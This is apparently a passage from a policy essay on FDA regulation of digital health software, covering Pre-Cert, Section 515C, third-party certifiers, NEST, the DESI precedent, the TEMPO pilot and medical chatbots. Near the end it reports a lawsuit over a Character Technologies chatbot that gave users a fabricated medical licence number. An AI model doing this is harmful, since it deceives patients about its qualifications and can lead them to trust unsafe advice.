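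This is much narrower than certifying a company. The maker of the melanoma app could plan to retrain its algorithm on more photographs, specify how accurate the new version must be, and release it if it met that standard. But the FDA would still review the original app and the plan. The plan would not help the company with its eczema app or with unforeseen changes to the melanoma app. Under Pre-Cert, a good appraisal of the company would have counted towards all of these.

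Section 515C therefore eases the problem of frequent updates, the best argument for Pre-Cert, without relying on the disputed assumption that a good company's next product will also be good.

### Outside certifiers

In *Questions About The FDA's New Framework For Digital Health*, Cortez, Terry and Cohen also worried about who would do the certifying, and they gave two discouraging examples. They said the certification of electronic health records under the federal "meaningful use" standards had produced decidedly mixed results. The operators of an early scheme for certifying health apps suspended it after people found serious flaws in some of the apps it had approved.

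The app scheme is the closer comparison. It shows that a certificate can mislead users when the certifier's checks miss serious faults. But neither example proves that government reviewers would do better. The authors noted that Britain's National Health Service had failed in its first attempt to curate medical apps, and that the FDA's new digital health unit would have only 13 engineers. They did not settle whether the unit or outside certifiers would produce more reliable evidence.

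The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 6* summarises the certification scheme in the 2015 House bill. A manufacturer would have picked an accredited assessor from an official list and paid it a negotiated fee. If the assessor certified the manufacturer's quality system, the manufacturer could have skipped some filings for changes to its devices, and the government would have had to rely on the certificate. Because manufacturers would have paid the assessors, the assessors would have had a reason to keep them happy, and the FDA would have had little room to overrule a certification. The outside appraisers in the Working Model would have had less power because they would only have reported to the FDA.

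In *Dangerous Times* (2018), the law professor Amy Kapczynski argues that markets sometimes produce workable certifiers but cannot produce outsiders able to validate drug trial results. Validation takes expertise, money and access to all the clinical data. Outsiders could do it properly only if the government turned them into something like small regulatory agencies.

By that reasoning, an outside body could plausibly check how a company tests its software and controls changes, but not whether its melanoma app works. The FDA's findings in 2022 were similar. It still thought an accredited third party might collect standardised data on companies, but it wanted to keep reviewing the clinical performance of many individual products.

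### Confidentiality and public scrutiny

The appraisal of a company also has to be credible to people who took no part in it. The FDA answered the senators' 2018 letter in June 2019 with 19 pages. Stawicki (2019) reports in *FDA's Special Treatment Of Big Tech Faces Mounting Scrutiny* that the senators sent ten more pages of questions on 30 October. They complained that the agency had given no further detail on the evidence it used to decide whether companies met its excellence principles. They also asked whether faster approvals were turning Americans into guinea pigs. Every product in the tests went through ordinary review, so that fear did not apply to them, but the question was a fair one about the programme the FDA hoped to build.

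Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told Stawicki that subjective criteria for medical devices lead to very low standards, and that prestigious companies had often hidden the risks of their products. Lisa Bollinger, a vice president at the biotechnology company Amgen, also had doubts. She had written to the FDA that it was unclear how a company could use the appraisal to show that it consistently produced adequate evidence of clinical effectiveness.

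The final report did little to answer these complaints. The FDA said its regulations did not allow it to disclose some of what participants had given it, because the material was privileged, confidential or a trade secret. It therefore described its observations in general terms and tied none of them to a company. Nobody outside the agency can use the report to check whether the FDA judged Apple, Fitbit and Roche by the same standard.

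Companies would probably not have opened their internal records without confidentiality protection, especially when the FDA could not compel them to. Confidentiality is a greater problem for company appraisals than for product reviews, because other researchers can test a melanoma app against biopsy results without seeing its code, but they have no comparable way to test a company's culture. The FDA could still have published more about its own work, such as how many companies it appraised, without revealing any company's secrets.

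## Evidence and the conditions for a sound regulatory experiment

Outsiders could not check how the FDA judged companies, but they might still have trusted the pilot if it had produced good evidence about products. In 2017, Cortez, Terry and Cohen were not sure that the new plan would produce much evidence before products went on sale. They wrote in *Questions About The FDA's New Framework For Digital Health* that a lack of robust review before sale can reduce demand. Doctors, insurers and patients have reason to avoid apps if they can't tell which ones are good.

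### What Cortez asks of an experiment

In the 2017 post, Cortez and his co-authors wanted reliable evidence for companies' claims and thought the FDA should keep its traditional enforcement tools. They also suggested that the agency be required to re-evaluate products regularly, as other countries were then considering. In the 2019 article, Cortez added that the experiments themselves need evaluation.

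A fixed date for re-evaluation requires the company to show by then that its product works. Otherwise, FDA staff must notice a problem and build a case against a product that people already use. The 2017 post did not propose an interval, and it would be hard to choose one for software that changes every few weeks.

European experience supports the general idea. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* compares schemes that let patients use devices early. When authorities allowed early use without transparent renewal criteria and explicit duties to collect structured data, the evidence tended to be insufficient and of little use to other hospitals and insurers. One-off exemptions also tended to leave clinicians and hospitals with the clinical and financial risk.

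To evaluate the experiment itself, the FDA would need to compare products from the new route with similar products from the ordinary one, using measures it had chosen beforehand. Pre-Cert had no such measures when its appraisals began.

### Why evidence after sale arrives late

In *A “DESI” for Devices?*, Herder and Cortez accept that evidence from routine use can be valuable. A controlled trial may miss risks that appear only when more people use a product for longer, and it may exaggerate benefits that depend on a strict protocol. But they doubt whether companies and the FDA will produce good evidence of this kind without further pressure.

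Late studies and rare penalties are only part of the problem. Herder and Cortez report that studies done after approval seldom improve on the evidence the FDA already had. They think the agency has too little legal power and too few resources to enforce its demands. They also note that the divisions that review products before sale dominate those that monitor them afterwards. Staff who find evidence against a product may therefore have to persuade more powerful colleagues to reverse an earlier decision.

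Much of the research behind this argument concerns drugs. Software companies might do better, because an app can record how people use it, while a drug company has to recruit patients and follow them for years. But easier data collection does not give a company more reason to look for evidence that its product doesn't work, because a study that finds no benefit can only hurt the company once the product is on sale.

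### The data network

The FDA looked to the National Evaluation System for health Technology (NEST) for much of this evidence. NEST, a public-private initiative led by the agency's device centre, draws on health records, insurance claims, pharmacy records, device registries and data from patients. By 2019 its network included more than 195 hospitals, 3,942 outpatient clinics and 15 registry networks.

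Hospitals record the same event in different ways, so NEST was to organise their data into common formats for information such as diagnoses, procedures and laboratory tests. Researchers could then study the same question across many hospitals. The FDA first proposed the system to spot safety problems early, but later broadened it to also support decisions made before devices go on sale.

NEST approved 20 test cases in 2018 and 2019. One used insurance claims to study whether to extend the approved uses of certain heart devices to children with congenital heart disease. Another used health records and patients' own data to study how well the Apple Watch's electrocardiogram detects irregular heart rhythms. Expert committees worked on the quality of the data and the methods of analysis.

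Herder and Cortez thought NEST could make real-world evidence considerably more rigorous, but they doubted that it would be enough. NEST also suits some products better than others. A hospital records the implantation of a heart device, and an insurer usually pays for it. If someone downloads an eczema app at home, there may be no hospital or insurance record of it. NEST would therefore have little information about many of the low-risk products that Pre-Cert was meant to release without review.

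### Outside panels for drugs, 1963 to 1984

Herder and Cortez's proposal draws on the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation programme, or DESI. Between 1938 and 1962, a company had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Thousands of older drugs still on sale had never been formally evaluated for effectiveness. Congress had not explicitly told the FDA to review them, but the agency read the new law as a mandate to do so.

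The FDA lacked the staff for the job. It also lacked the scientific standing to defend unpopular withdrawals, which is partly why it turned to the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council. A central committee set the procedures, and thirty panels, made up of a chair and about six experts, each reviewed one therapeutic category. The panels worked confidentially and read the existing medical literature without doing new research. For each use of a drug, a panel advised the FDA whether the drug was effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. The programme eventually covered more than 16,000 uses.

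The FDA then announced hundreds of withdrawals, and drug companies sued. They objected mainly to the summary procedures that let the agency withdraw a drug without a full hearing, and less to the outside experts. In 1973 the Supreme Court sided with the FDA, holding that a company had no right to a full hearing unless it first produced substantial evidence that its drug worked. This made the programme practical, because the FDA did not have to hold a trial-like proceeding for every drug that lacked good studies.

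### How the idea would transfer to devices

Herder and Cortez want outsiders both to produce new evidence from the routine use of devices and to judge that evidence. Neither DESI nor NEST combined these two jobs. NEST or another body could then recommend anything from a label change to withdrawal. The FDA would still decide, but the recommendation would be public, so the agency would need to give convincing reasons for rejecting it.

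For the melanoma app, outside researchers could link its results to patients' later diagnoses, including for patients whose lesions it had classified as harmless. That would reveal cancers the app missed, which the company's own monitoring is likely to overlook. A panel of dermatologists could then advise the FDA on whether the app should stay on the market.

Herder and Cortez think existing law is flexible enough to let the FDA use outside reviewers. Congress gave expert panels the first review of devices that were on sale before 1976, and the FDA may consult advisory committees and use outside information when deciding whether to withdraw a premarket approval. But most medical software never goes through premarket approval, so the legal argument is weaker for software than for implants. Herder and Cortez concede that heavier reliance on outside reviewers might need clearer support from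 Congress.

They expect manufacturers to sue, as drug companies did. Some lower courts have since accepted very weak evidence as "substantial". If a company could demand a full hearing by producing even a little data, outside review would save little time.

Herder and Cortez are also unsure that NEST's academics would receive the deference that the National Academy once did. Elite universities already have relationships with the FDA, and conflicts of interest have plagued its advisory committees. Because some private certifiers have performed poorly, they want ordinary government enforcement as a backstop. Scientists also disagree about how strong different kinds of real-world evidence are and when they justify action. As a partial answer, Herder and Cortez propose publishing the data, analyses and recommendations so that others can criticise them.

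Speed is another difficulty. DESI took more than twenty years to review drugs whose ingredients stayed the same. If a panel spent two years reviewing an app, the version it reviewed might no longer be in use. Outside reviewers would have to judge software again after each important change, which would cost much more than a single review.

### TEMPO

In *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), the FDA announced another attempt to gather evidence from products in use. Cortez set out his conditions years before this pilot, so the following comparison is not his. Of the three changes he identified in 2019, TEMPO keeps only the move from premarket to postmarket evidence. The FDA selects individual devices instead of certifying companies, and it does not use outside certifiers.

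A manufacturer that joins asks the FDA not to enforce certain requirements for its device. It can then offer the device without premarket authorisation, but only for care under ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model. Under ACCESS, Medicare makes recurring payments to organisations that manage patients' chronic conditions, and ties the payments to measurable results. The manufacturer collects data on how the device performs and shares them with the FDA. The agency expects the manufacturer to use those data later in an ordinary application for authorisation.

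The FDA plans to select up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas:

- early heart, kidney and metabolic problems, such as high blood pressure and prediabetes
- more advanced disease of the same kinds, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease
- chronic musculoskeletal pain
- depression or anxiety

That would allow roughly forty participants, compared with nine in Pre-Cert. The notice relies on information requests that the Office of Management and Budget had already approved, which is presumably how the FDA avoided the earlier limit.

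Devices must not present a potential for serious risk, and patients must use them as part of clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The melanoma and eczema apps could not join because the pilot does not cover those conditions.

The FDA began taking statements of interest in its TEMPO pilot on 2 January 2026 and announced the first participant, the glucose monitor maker Dexcom, on 22 July. Dexcom's Glucose Health Program gives patients and clinicians real-time data and AI-generated insights. Dexcom intends it to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, and it may also help people with prediabetes lower their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several weeks. The FDA was still considering other companies and had set no closing date. In *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency states that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices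 it selects are effective for the uses under test.

The FDA asks prospective participants for performance goals and a statistical analysis plan. This improves on Pre-Cert, because a company that has named its goals in advance cannot so easily pick flattering ones later. But the FDA does not ask for a comparison group in the notice. If HbA1c falls among Dexcom's users, the fall might be partly or wholly due to their clinicians' advice, new medication or a change of diet.

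It is also unclear how much the data will count towards authorisation. Even Parks and Shick (2026), industry consultants who strongly favour the pilot, are unsure in *The TEMPO program and the future of digital mental health regulation* whether companies will still need a trial against a sham treatment. The companies also collect the data on their own products, an arrangement that Herder and Cortez wanted to change. Medicare plans to publish risk-adjusted results in a public directory, but it pays for all of a patient's care, so those results may reveal little about any one device.

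A participant proposes a schedule of interim reports, for instance every six months, and a date for its marketing application. This lets the FDA re-evaluate the product regularly, but the agency has not set a common deadline or announced what will happen to a company that misses its own.

TEMPO does best on the enforcement condition. Because the FDA has not authorised the device, it can start enforcing the law again if the data are disappointing, without having to withdraw an authorisation. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*, Medicare also expects the use of a device to follow any plan for managing risks and reporting data that the manufacturer has discussed with the FDA. A company that neglects its data might therefore lose access to ACCESS patients as well as the FDA's forbearance. It is less certain whether the FDA would act against a device that thousands of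 patients had come to rely on.

Some safeguards depend on what the FDA negotiates with each company. Parks and Shick say the agency expects every participant to have a compliant quality management system, the set of procedures by which a company controls design and corrects faults. But according to the FDA's answers in *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company may ask the agency not to enforce some of the quality rules. A company may also ask for relief from the rules on informed consent and ethics review. That request deserves particular care, because patients would be using a device whose benefits the FDA has not evaluated.

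One of the FDA's stated aims for the pilot is to evaluate "a risk-based enforcement approach", which is close to what Cortez asked for in 2019. But the FDA's notice calls for performance goals only for the devices, not for the pilot itself. The FDA has not explained what results would lead it to expand or abandon this approach. It also wants a broad mix of manufacturers, which will help it learn about different companies but make the selected devices hard to compare with devices outside the pilot.

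If more suitable companies apply than the FDA can take, it could choose among them by lottery, a kind of design that Chien defends. It could then compare whether the selected companies reached authorisation sooner and with better evidence than those not selected. With ten places in each area, the comparison would be rough but more informative than a collection of success stories. Morgan Lewis doubts that TEMPO will have much effect on FDA regulation in any case.

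### Medical chatbots

Parks and Shick think TEMPO best suits companies that offer mental health support through large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The only applications they know of that the FDA has actively engaged with use these models. Many other companies stay outside FDA review by making modest claims, such as that a product helps users maintain coping skills, even when it does much of what a therapist does.

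In *Chat M.D.* (2026), an article in the Journal of Law and the Biosciences, Cortez observes that guidelines for medical AI recommend hundreds of standards, such as transparency and trustworthiness, but that most writers discuss which standards to adopt rather than how to turn them into law. He proposes treating language models like new medical professionals, who must meet minimum standards of competence and responsibility. He would also hold the models to measurable standards of safety and performance, as regulators do with products. Payment incentives and legal liability would back up both sets of standards.

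The professional standards alone would repeat a weakness of Pre-Cert. An examination is a reasonable test of a doctor because someone who passes it has usually also trained with patients. A chatbot could pass the same examination and still miss an emergency when a frightened person describes the symptoms badly, and its developer might replace the model a few months later. Product standards address these problems more directly, because a regulator could measure how often a particular version misses emergencies and repeat the test after an update. The professional standards are more useful for duties that a performance score does not measure, such as referring a patient to someone better qualified.

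Recent lawsuits have used both ideas. In May 2026 Pennsylvania used its medical licensing law against Character Technologies, whose platform hosted a chatbot that gave a fabricated licence number. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026) at Harvard reports that in another case against the company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech and let a product liability claim proceed. Such lawsuits usually follow an injury or a complaint, so they cannot replace testing before release. Payment incentives could encourage such testing for chatbots that Medicare or an insurer pays for, but they would have little effect on general-purpose chatbots that people consult at home for free.
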